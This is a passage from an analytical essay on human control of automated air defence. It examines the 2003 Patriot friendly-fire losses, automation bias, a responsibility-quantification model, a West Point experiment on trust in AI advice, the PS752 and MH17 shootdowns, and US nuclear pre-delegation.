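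There was also a failure on the ground, where the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes would have mattered only if the Tornado's fault had left Mode 1 working, since an IFF transponder without power could not have answered in any mode.

The missing codes may have had the same cause as the crew's limited view of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The board called this "autonomous" operation, although the Army's later definition requires a complete loss of contact, which the crew had not suffered. The crew did lack the wider air picture, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken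 IFF.

The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, although early press accounts had suggested that it returned outside the zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The board faulted the planners, who had written the procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

The American investigation reached a narrower conclusion. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the training and the battery's isolation. Its finding is more useful because a transponder can fail at any time, and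 every other safeguard against a mistaken launch had already failed.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They improvised a way to put a person back in the loop by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but having crews switch their launchers to standby. The software could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

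On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, on their way back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the findings US Central Command released 20 months later. One Patriot battery told the air defence command centre that it had detected an Iraqi missile, and the centre accepted the track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and nearby troops. Each report made the soldiers at all three posts more confident that the missile was real. The centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors.

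Hawley gives a different and more specific account of that order. The tactical director at the battalion's control post said, "Bring your launchers to ready," because he wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

These may well be two descriptions of the same words, one by their effect and the other by their intention, but the difference affects what the case can teach. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites both Patriot losses as automation bias and says that people were in the loop each time, with the final decision on firing. If Hawley is right, that is true of the F/A-18 only in a limited sense, because the person whose order released the missile did not know that he was giving permission.

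The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. In Central Command's account, soldiers mistook the jet for a missile, whereas in Hawley's, electromagnetic interference had produced a track with no object behind it. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead. In Hawley's account, even a perfect IFF reply from the F/A-18 would not have prevented the shootdown, because the crews were not looking at its track.

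On either account, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed. The soldiers treated the two reports as independent, but two radars of the same type, running similar software, can make the same error for the same reason.

Opinions on blame were just as divided. An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and doubted that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not specify which ones.

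### Taking away the authority to fire

Patriot units in Iraq worked under the Air Force's operational control, and after the second loss the Air Force withdrew their engagement authority, even for self-defence. Hawley writes that from then on a battery could fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

This would have prevented the Tornado's loss if the officer asked had a better picture than the battery. It also made Patriot nearly useless against the missiles it was there to stop. A request had to go from the battery to its battalion and then to the Air Force, and the answer had to come back. In the invented example earlier, a missile flying at 750 metres per second left time for only one ten-second relay, even with the crew and every superior paying attention. Hawley judges that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for such requests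 to be practical, and says the decision took Patriot "out of the fight".

The ban's effect on missile defence was never tested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Holding fire before then would have left defended areas exposed to nine Iraqi missiles, by the Defense Science Board's count. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. The ban also meant that batteries were not permitted to fire at a real anti-radiation missile.

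Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force and that the Air Force kept engagement authority for any Patriot shot. By the end of 2020 the Army's manual was looser on both ballistic missiles and self-defence. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because orders in a given theatre can differ from published doctrine.

### Why supervision failed

The Army's first response was to put people back in control. Within months, its lessons-learned centre produced a briefing recommending that the Army run the systems manually and avoid "autonomous fire units", batteries working on their own (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The Defense Science Board also asked for more operator involvement, and for new software, displays and training to support it.

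The Board's figures show why trusting the software had seemed reasonable. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, and Patriot fired at two of them by mistake, or about one in 20,000. A crew could have watched friendly aircraft for the whole war without seeing such an error. But there were only nine real missiles to fire at, so two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, killed friendly aircrew. An operator can therefore be right that the system is almost never wrong about aircraft and still have good reason to doubt a particular alarm.

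In a third incident, nobody was there to question the system's identification of a target. According to Government Executive, a crew left their system on automatic while they took cover, and it wrongly identified an American F-16 as an enemy and targeted it. The Defense Science Board's account indicates that the F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired on it.

#### Vigilance

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley essentially answers that nobody can do it reliably. Watching for a rare fault is mentally hard and stressful, and people are bad at keeping it up when nothing happens for hours.

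Even an operator who notices that something is wrong may be slow to act. Someone who has been monitoring an engagement, rather than controlling it step by step, first has to work out what led up to the problem. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as this scramble to catch up. Over months, monitoring also erodes the skills operators need to intervene. According to the Army's briefing, Patriot's tactical control officers had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

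Hawley therefore thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic weapon reliably. He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, and a crew that distrusts the system too much could lose that battle. This leaves crews on what he calls the "dangerous middle ground", where they still need to step in but are poorly placed to do it.

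#### Training

Before 2003, the Army's training concentrated on certifying crews to go on shift. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised it for "rote drills" in place of critical thinking, and Hawley notes that drilled operators, like the software, do well until something unfamiliar happens. He argues that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a simpler one, because the operator has to know how the software reaches its conclusions to tell when it has gone wrong. A crew without that knowledge can do little except let the machine run, even if the rules require human control.

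After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight to engagement decisions, officially accepted that the system could be wrong, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators how to query the software's classifications. In 2017, Hawley complained that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

Hawley has a stake in this account because he had predicted the trouble and the Army had ignored him. He also reports observations without error rates or comparison groups. But the British board and the Defense Science Board, which had no earlier warnings of their own to vindicate, independently found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

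Their agreement also suggests that "automation bias", which describes a failing in an individual operator, is too narrow a term for what happened to the Tornado. The Patriot crew checked by IFF and then did what their rules and instructors had told them to do, so most of the misplaced trust was the institution's.

### Measuring the operator's share

Hawley's point that a person at the console may contribute very little can be put in numbers. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much of a system's behaviour comes from its human operator. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

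*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. For a weapon that classifies targets and involves a person in the decision to fire, the human share of responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the outcome (fire or not) and *Y* is the machine's classification. The denominator is the total uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if knowing the classification does not help predict what the operator will do. "Responsibility" here means causal influence, which does not settle who is to blame.

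In an invented example, software examines 100 objects and labels 20 of them "target". The operator agrees with 18 of those labels, rejects two, and never fires at the other 80. The weapon therefore fires at 18 objects in 100, so the entropy of the firing outcome, *H*(*Z*), is 0.68 bits. Among the 20 labelled objects it fires 90 per cent of the time, an entropy of 0.47 bits. Among the other 80 the entropy is zero. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.094 bits, and dividing this by 0.68 gives a human share of about 14 per cent.

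The result of this calculation is the same whether the operator works by approval or by veto. Under approval the operator presses "fire" 18 times, and under veto presses "stop" twice, but the same missiles fly. Douer and Meyer also conclude from their model that the difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop is not always as large as people assume.

They acknowledge that they reach it by leaving time out. Suppose the operator fails to respond in time to half of the 20 "target" labels and decides as before on the rest.

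| | Enough time, either rule | Too little time, approval | Too little time, veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with no response | 0 | 10, none fired at | 10, all fired at |
| Objects fired at | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Uncertainty about firing | 0.68 bits | 0.44 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Uncertainty left once the label is known | 0.094 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.057 bits |
| Human share | 14% | 45% | 8% |

Under the approval rule, ten possible attackers now get through because nobody answered, while under the veto rule the system fires ten missiles without anyone having judged the targets. This is the realistic case for a missile crew with a minute or less to decide.

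The table also shows a weakness in using the score this way. Under approval, the human share triples even though the operator made half as many decisions. The formula counts a missed prompt as a human contribution because the miss makes the outcome harder to predict from the machine's label. A high score therefore shows that the person changed the outcome, but not that they judged well.

In their calculations, Douer and Meyer vary how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. In their main example, the human share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because the operator has little reason to defer to a weak machine.

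These figures assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is and has a separate source of information. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little separate information, because almost everything they knew came from their own radar, through the software that had made the mistake. By this formula, an operator who sees only the machine's label and follows any fixed rule about it has a share of zero, regardless of the number of confirmation steps. Restoring the battery's link to the wider air picture would have done more for human control than adding another such step.

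### An experiment with West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested directly whether future officers accept bad advice from a machine. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course, and 45 per cent of those invited took part, in May 2025. The researchers drew the comparison group from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which two of them had reported earlier, and kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

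Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of these rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the source of the recommendation as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

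The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 per cent, including rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). On both measures, cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

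The cadets also rightly paid attention to testing, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made no significant difference to them. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advice.

The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may be responsible, but say they cannot prove it. The study did not randomly assign people to a military education, so other differences between the groups could also contribute. The academy selects its students, the cadets did much better in practice (77 per cent correct against the public's 52), and the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap.

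Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine that deserves trust. But the number of rounds they analysed roughly matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, and only around half of those contained correct advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. Those people agreed with the AI, so the figure is weak evidence of algorithm aversion among soldiers.

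Their historical example is also not quite right. They write that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and that the *Vincennes* crew rejected this. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the crew disregarded correct data rather than a correct identification, which is a narrower form of the same error.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The other studies of military users they cite deal mainly with attitudes. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed US cadets in 2024, and Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment in the US military in 2025, asking people to judge hypothetical systems whose features varied. Kahn and colleagues summarise that work as showing that some military respondents trust AI in principle but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. Horowitz and colleagues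 point to an earlier survey in which troops who direct air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones, though other military personnel disputed that this finding reflected practice in the field.

### From the laboratory to the missile crew

Most of the differences between a Patriot operator and a cadet looking at a picture for ten seconds make the operator's task harder. The cadet can check the advice against the aircraft in the picture, while the operator sees a symbol showing the software's interpretation, which operators in 2003 had few means of checking.

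The error rate differs even more. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas Patriot was wrong about a tiny fraction of the aircraft it could observe. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Horowitz and colleagues describe the same pattern in flight simulators, where people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it did not flag and followed it when their training suggested it was wrong. The 8 per cent among cadets may therefore be too low for a crew whose system has been right for months.

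The survey also had no equivalent of automatic mode, in which a Patriot operator follows bad advice by doing nothing; participants had to act to follow it. They worked alone, in a session that typically took 12 minutes, with no long, dull night shift beforehand and no missile apparently heading for them. Nobody had ordered them to trust the adviser. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures that require soldiers to trust a system too much could produce the same errors in people with no bias of their own, which is close to what the British board found in the Tornado case.

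Some differences favour the crew, whose operators know their equipment, practise together, and have learned since 2003 to question the system's classifications. The experiment gives some support to that kind of training, since a group with more knowledge of AI can be much harder to mislead, but it cannot be used to estimate the error rate of a battery at war.

The closest evidence to that comes from the Army's operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, which used trained crews and the real system. Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in these tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met a situation they had no training for.

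## Flight PS752: a missile crew that could not reach its command

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just taken off for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. The operator tried to report a target, got no answer, and launched two missiles, although the crew's rules required them to hold fire. Like the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado in 2003, they could see little of the airspace around them, but the Patriot crew's rules had allowed them to fire.

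Almost everything known about the crew's actions comes from Iran. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran published a factual account, *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. The most detailed outside check is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a forensic team that could use classified intelligence but had no access to the witnesses or the launcher's recorders. Canada was not a neutral party, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. Even so, its team largely agreed with Iran about who fired and why, but disagreed about how much that explains.

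### An open airport among missile launchers

Five days earlier, a US drone strike had killed Major General Qassem Soleimani of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force separate from Iran's regular army. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran retaliated by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Iran expected the Americans to strike back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile missile units into position around the capital. No American attack came, but Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, later said crews had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles over the air defence network.

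Civil flights continued. Iran's armed forces had rated the risk of their crews mistaking an airliner for an enemy as "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four routes in western Iran, and "low" for departures from Tehran's Imam Khomeini International Airport. Controllers cleared the western routes from about 5:15, three hours after the missile strike, on the grounds that there would be no time to divert aircraft there if the Americans attacked. The Government of Canada's team thought there would also be no time to divert aircraft around Tehran, where the IRGC had put launchers under the paths of arriving and departing flights. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said later that month that the decision to keep the airspace open had been both technical and political.

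The "low" risk estimate left out mistakes by missile operators, which had contributed to the Patriot losses in 2003. After the crash, the armed forces repeated the assessment with such mistakes included and still concluded that the flight had been safe to dispatch. One shootdown does not prove a "low" estimate wrong, but it is hard to see what evidence could have changed that conclusion.

Iran gave the airlines no warning. At 3:40 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American carriers from Tehran's airspace, citing "the potential for miscalculation or misidentification", but it did not send its notices to Ukraine.

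Only one of Iran's precautions applied to Flight PS752. From about 4 a.m., airliners needed military approval to start their engines, which was meant to let the air defence network identify each flight before takeoff. The Ukrainian crew asked for approval at 5:51. The tower passed the request through the area control centre to a military coordination centre, and the approval came back at 5:55.

### Forty-three seconds

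The unit that fired was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radars and missiles on one vehicle and has a crew of three or four. The times below are in Tehran time and come from Iran's final report, as relayed by the Government of Canada.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The Tor moves 100 metres, and its crew fail to realign it to north |
| 06:07 | The crew switch the Tor from standby to operation |
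| 06:12 | Flight PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft |
| 06:14:19 | He reports the target, but the message does not reach the coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The first warhead explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

A Tor launcher must be aligned to north to show its operator a target's true direction. According to Iran's final report, this launcher's alignment was off by 105 degrees. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran had earlier put the error at 107 degrees and given enough detail to reconstruct the display. Measured clockwise from north, the airliner was at 143 degrees from the launcher, to the south-east, and flying north-west. With 107 degrees added, it appeared at 250 degrees, to the west-south-west, roughly where an attack from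 Iraq would have come from, and seemed to be flying north-east towards Tehran.

The error rotated the whole picture around the launcher but changed nothing else, so the picture still showed correctly how fast an aircraft was approaching and whether it was climbing. In principle, the operator could have noticed that the target he took for a cruise missile was gaining height like an airliner after take-off, but the Canadian team could not establish how precisely this Tor measured altitude.

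The operator had little else to help him identify the aircraft. His screen probably showed an unidentified object as a plain symbol. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF sets are known to use a different radio band from civil transponders, so the Tor may have been unable to read it. The Tor also has a television camera, which might have picked up the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark. Iran has not disclosed whether the operator used the camera.

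Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. He may have meant only the last stage of the decision, because by Iran's timings the operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to report it. The operator launched the second missile 13 seconds after the first warhead exploded, when he could see that the target was still flying. Missile experts told the Government of Canada's team that the operator could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance.

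### A rule against firing without an answer

Under Iran's rules, an operator who could not reach the coordination centre and had received no order to fire was not authorised to fire. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran described this rule as another layer of protection against error. The US Army's rule is more permissive and lets a crew keep fighting an enemy that has cut its communications.

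Iran's rule guards against a crew firing without enough information to identify the target. But jamming, or just an overloaded network, can stop working launchers from firing, and a crew who believe that a missile is coming must then hold fire. This drawback became more serious in 2025, when Israel began killing Iran's most senior commanders.

The American "weapons tight" rule might well have permitted this launch, because the operator had classified the object as a threat. Iran's rule, which was safer for a launcher near an airport, prohibited it.

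Another advantage of Iran's rule is that the crew do not have to work out why nobody is answering. For the first 20 seconds, a jammed link, a full channel and an officer busy with another call are hard to tell apart, and the crew must hold fire in all three cases. An American crew have to establish that they have lost contact before they can use the wider powers of a unit on its own.

But the rule depended on the operator's obedience, because the Tor could launch without any signal from the centre. After a night of warnings about cruise missiles, he was sitting in the kind of vehicle that attackers usually try to destroy first. A technical lock could have enforced the rule, but it would also have stopped the launcher from firing whenever the network failed, including during a real attack.

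### What the coordination centre could have told him

Iranian operators had to contact the coordination centre both to check what a target was and to get permission to fire. When the message failed, the operator could do neither. The lost-contact rule withheld permission to fire but provided no other way to check what the target was.

The armed forces had the airliner's flight plan and had approved its departure 17 minutes before take-off. Their civil-military coordination centre, inside Tehran's area control centre, was also receiving civil radar data and the flight's details. An officer with this information could have told the operator that a scheduled airliner was climbing out of Imam Khomeini airport. Comparing positions would probably also have exposed the alignment error, because the operator would have reported a target where the civil radar showed none.

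The officers he was trying to reach, however, may not have had this information. Iran has not shown that the civil-military centre passed the flight's details down to the Tor's command post, and the Canadian government's team could not establish how the two were connected. If the details stopped higher up, a working radio might not have saved the aircraft. The operator would have described a cruise missile approaching from Iraq, and a superior who knew nothing else might have approved the shot, as the admiral in Bahrain did for the *Vincennes*.

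The take-off clearance had the same weakness. It gave military headquarters advance notice of each flight, but the crew in a position to fire needed that notice most. Iran's investigators reported that the clearance procedure worked as planned. If so, the plan did not guarantee that the notice would reach the crew.

Some forces with older missile systems mark civil air routes by hand on the radar display, so that crews still have some information about civil traffic when the radio fails. On the display of the crew that shot down PS752, which was turned by 105 degrees, the airliner would have appeared well outside its marked route and might have looked even more suspicious. The markings would have helped only if the crew had watched several flights and wondered why all of them were in the wrong place.

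### Blaming the operator

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran described four successive errors: the crew did not align the launcher, its message did not reach command, the operator misidentified the aircraft, and he fired without an order. Its investigators argued that the airliner would have survived if any one of these had not happened. They found no fault with the flight, which was following its normal path. They also argued convincingly against simply punishing individuals, because underlying causes that are not found and removed "will still be lurking for others".

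The final report did not pursue this. It named the immediate cause as the two missile launches and the explosion of the first warhead near the aircraft, according to AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021). Of the military's conduct, it covered only the operator's errors and treated the rest as outside its remit. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which had a limited role in the investigation as an expert observer, objected to this.

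The Government of Canada's team accepted much of what Iran had reported. They found it likely that the operator mistook the airliner for an enemy, had no information contradicting the claim that he fired without approval, and found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the attack. But they criticised Iran for not examining the command system above him. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought that either the communications system or the staff handling the messages had probably been overwhelmed. An overloaded network should have affected other crews too, but Iran did not report whether it had. Iran also did not explain what backup channels existed or what the other people in the vehicle were doing.

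They also believed that the Tor crew's superiors had very likely missed many chances to notice the alignment error. The Tor had been in the area for about six hours, and eight airliners had left Imam Khomeini since the strike on Iraq. If the display was already wrong, each would have seemed to come from the wrong direction. An operator who followed the procedure would have reported them, and a competent command post would have seen that the positions did not match.

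This argument holds only if the Tor was switched on. According to Iran, the error arose only when the unit moved at 4:54, and the unit then stayed on standby until 6:07. The last airliner before Flight PS752 took off at 5:39, so on this account PS752 was the first departure the crew could have seen with the faulty alignment.

The Canadian team reasonably rejected this account because a launcher on the highest alert was unlikely to have spent over an hour on standby, and a move of 100 metres would not normally require realignment. But the team's own version does not explain why nobody fired at the four airliners that left on similar paths between 5:00 and 5:39. If they too looked like attackers from Iraq, either the crew held fire or someone identified them correctly, and the team cited no record of any exchange identifying them. The launcher's recorders could probably settle the matter, but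 Iran has not given outside investigators access to them.

The case against the senior officers does not depend on the answer. They had the launcher on the highest alert near a busy airport, and they took part in the decision to keep the airport open. The operator controlled neither. A better-trained operator might have saved this flight, but later flights would still have depended on every crew around Tehran avoiding a serious mistake.

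The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims rejects the explanation of human error, calling the evidence for it "contrived, misleading, self-serving, and unsubstantiated". Iran gave the families reasons for distrust. Officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and bulldozers were clearing the crash site within hours. This conduct shows that Iran tried to hide the cause, but it is much weaker evidence that the operator knew he was firing at an airliner.

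### MH17: a launcher without its battery

The crew near Tehran had a command system but lost contact with it. The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard, seem to have had much less support. They used a Buk, a Russian-made system with a longer range than the Tor. In a normal Buk battery, a command vehicle and a separate search radar find targets and assign them to several launch vehicles. Each launch vehicle also has its own radar and can fire alone, but its radar covers only part of the sky.

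In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague found that a Buk launcher brought from Russia had fired the missile from farmland near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist-held territory. The court convicted three men in their absence for their part in deploying it and acquitted a fourth. It could not establish who had ordered the launch or why. The judges accepted that the crew may have meant to hit a military aircraft, but held that this did not excuse the defendants, who had no legal right to shoot down military aircraft either.

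A rule like Iran's would have been of little use to a crew in this position unless they had treated the whole deployment as a loss of contact and never fired. Keeping airliners away was the better protection. After MH17, Dutch investigators urged states to close or restrict airspace in good time and to warn airlines of military threats. Iran had this advice in January 2020, as well as its own experience of losing Flight 655.

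### Courts and aviation agencies

Iranian military prosecutors indicted ten people, without at first disclosing who they were or what they had done. A military court in Tehran convicted all ten in April 2023. It gave the longest sentence to the commander of the Tor unit, for firing against orders, and sentenced the other nine to between one and three years. The commander's longer sentence fits the official account, in which the crew of one vehicle was mostly at fault.

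The Ontario Superior Court held in 2021 that the shootdown was intentional and an act of terrorism. Iran did not defend the case, so no one challenged the evidence. A month later, the Canadian forensic team reported finding no sign of premeditation. In 2024 the same court held that Ukraine International Airlines had failed to show that it was free of negligence in letting the flight depart, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025.

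Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have also brought two cases against Iran as a state. In July 2023 they sued at the International Court of Justice under the 1971 Montreal Convention, which requires states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aircraft. In January 2024 they opened a second case before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, under the treaty that bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the Court the following month.

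The ICAO case could address the question that Iran's investigators left out, because it concerns the state's conduct, not only that of the man who fired. The Council set a precedent in May 2025, when it found that Russia had breached the same treaty over MH17, although no court had identified the crew who launched the missile.

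## Shoot-down authority at the top of government

Military officers or crews decided to fire in all the cases so far. Governments reserve some of these decisions for political leaders, usually because the weapon is nuclear or the target is an airliner carrying passengers. A president or minister can weigh consequences that a missile crew cannot, but is further from the radar and may be hard to reach in time.

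### Nuclear weapons against bombers

In the 1950s the United States feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers, and its anti-aircraft weapons were not accurate enough to stop fast, high-flying aircraft reliably. A small nuclear warhead made up for poor aim because it destroyed everything within a wide radius, including the bombs the aircraft carried. But any use of a nuclear weapon required the president's explicit permission.

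In February 1955, a panel of scientists and engineers led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised President Dwight Eisenhower to give the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" in air defence. The panel's reasoning appears in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a set of declassified documents with commentary. Defenders had to engage bombers as soon as they identified them, while the aircraft were still far from their targets, and the short, hectic period after detection might leave no time to consult the president. The panel thought the danger to people on the ground was slight, since all the air defence warheads together would have roughly the explosive power of one strategic bomb.

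A practice alert in June 1955 gave the argument some indirect support. The Department of Defense (1956) told Eisenhower that the alert had shown a risk of serious delays in authorisation and notification, even without an attack to disrupt the officials involved. The exercise concerned the transfer of weapons from civilian to military custody, which did not include permission to use them.

Eisenhower signed the authorisation for air defence on 18 April 1956, more than eight months before the first of the new weapons, the Genie air-to-air rocket, entered service. It was a form of pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates authority in advance in case they cannot reach their superiors or have too little time to ask. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, later wrote in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that commanders could use nuclear weapons under specified conditions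 against an air attack on the United States and its territories, or in the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. A further provision is still secret.

General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continent's air defence, told a news magazine in 1957 that the president had approved the use of any available weapon "without reference to anybody" if a hostile aircraft was in the system. He added that his staff would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". A lack of time was enough to trigger this authority, even if the president was alive and in contact.

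### If nobody could reach the president

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a second, much wider authorisation. It covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. The main worry was that the attack itself would cut communications with the president.

The conditions were correspondingly stricter. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of the nuclear bomber force, certain senior commanders could act only when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or a lawful successor. Their authority ended as soon as they could communicate with either. They also had to make sure they did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation".

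The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to use all available means to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could assume that the United States was under attack only after establishing that communication was impossible. Much of the surrounding text is secret, so other safeguards may have applied. Still, a failed communications link is weak evidence of war, as the Tor operator's unanswered message near Tehran showed.

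Officials tried to confine the wider authority to major attacks. Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, summarises a February 1957 version that ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president. Lay found gaps when he reviewed the draft instructions in 1958. A single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater apparently counted as a major attack. Commanders could also assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

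Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. According to Burr (2001), a historian at the National Security Archive, Eisenhower objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. Lay quotes a rule that the authority could go no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces.

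Presidents gave commanders more freedom in air defence because they expected a mistake there to do less harm. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Lyndon Johnson that commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting him only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. The National Security Archive reports that Eisenhower had considered such use "a very much less serious matter" than the destruction of cities. For other attacks, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president, as far as the survival of the command allowed.

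### Always and never

Nuclear planners call the underlying difficulty the always/never problem. The weapons must always be usable if the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and nobody may ever use them by accident or without authority. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a US Senate committee that measures that help meet one requirement can undermine the other. Pre-delegation, for example, makes it harder for an enemy to disable the arsenal with a first strike, but it raises the chance that a confused or disobedient officer will use a weapon.

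Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third requirement, civilian control. They see advantages in pre-delegation. It costs almost nothing compared with communications built to survive a nuclear war, and the president can make the conditions as strict as desired. It is also quicker than following the legal line of succession. An attack might kill or cut off the successors, and most of them would be unprepared to run a nuclear war.

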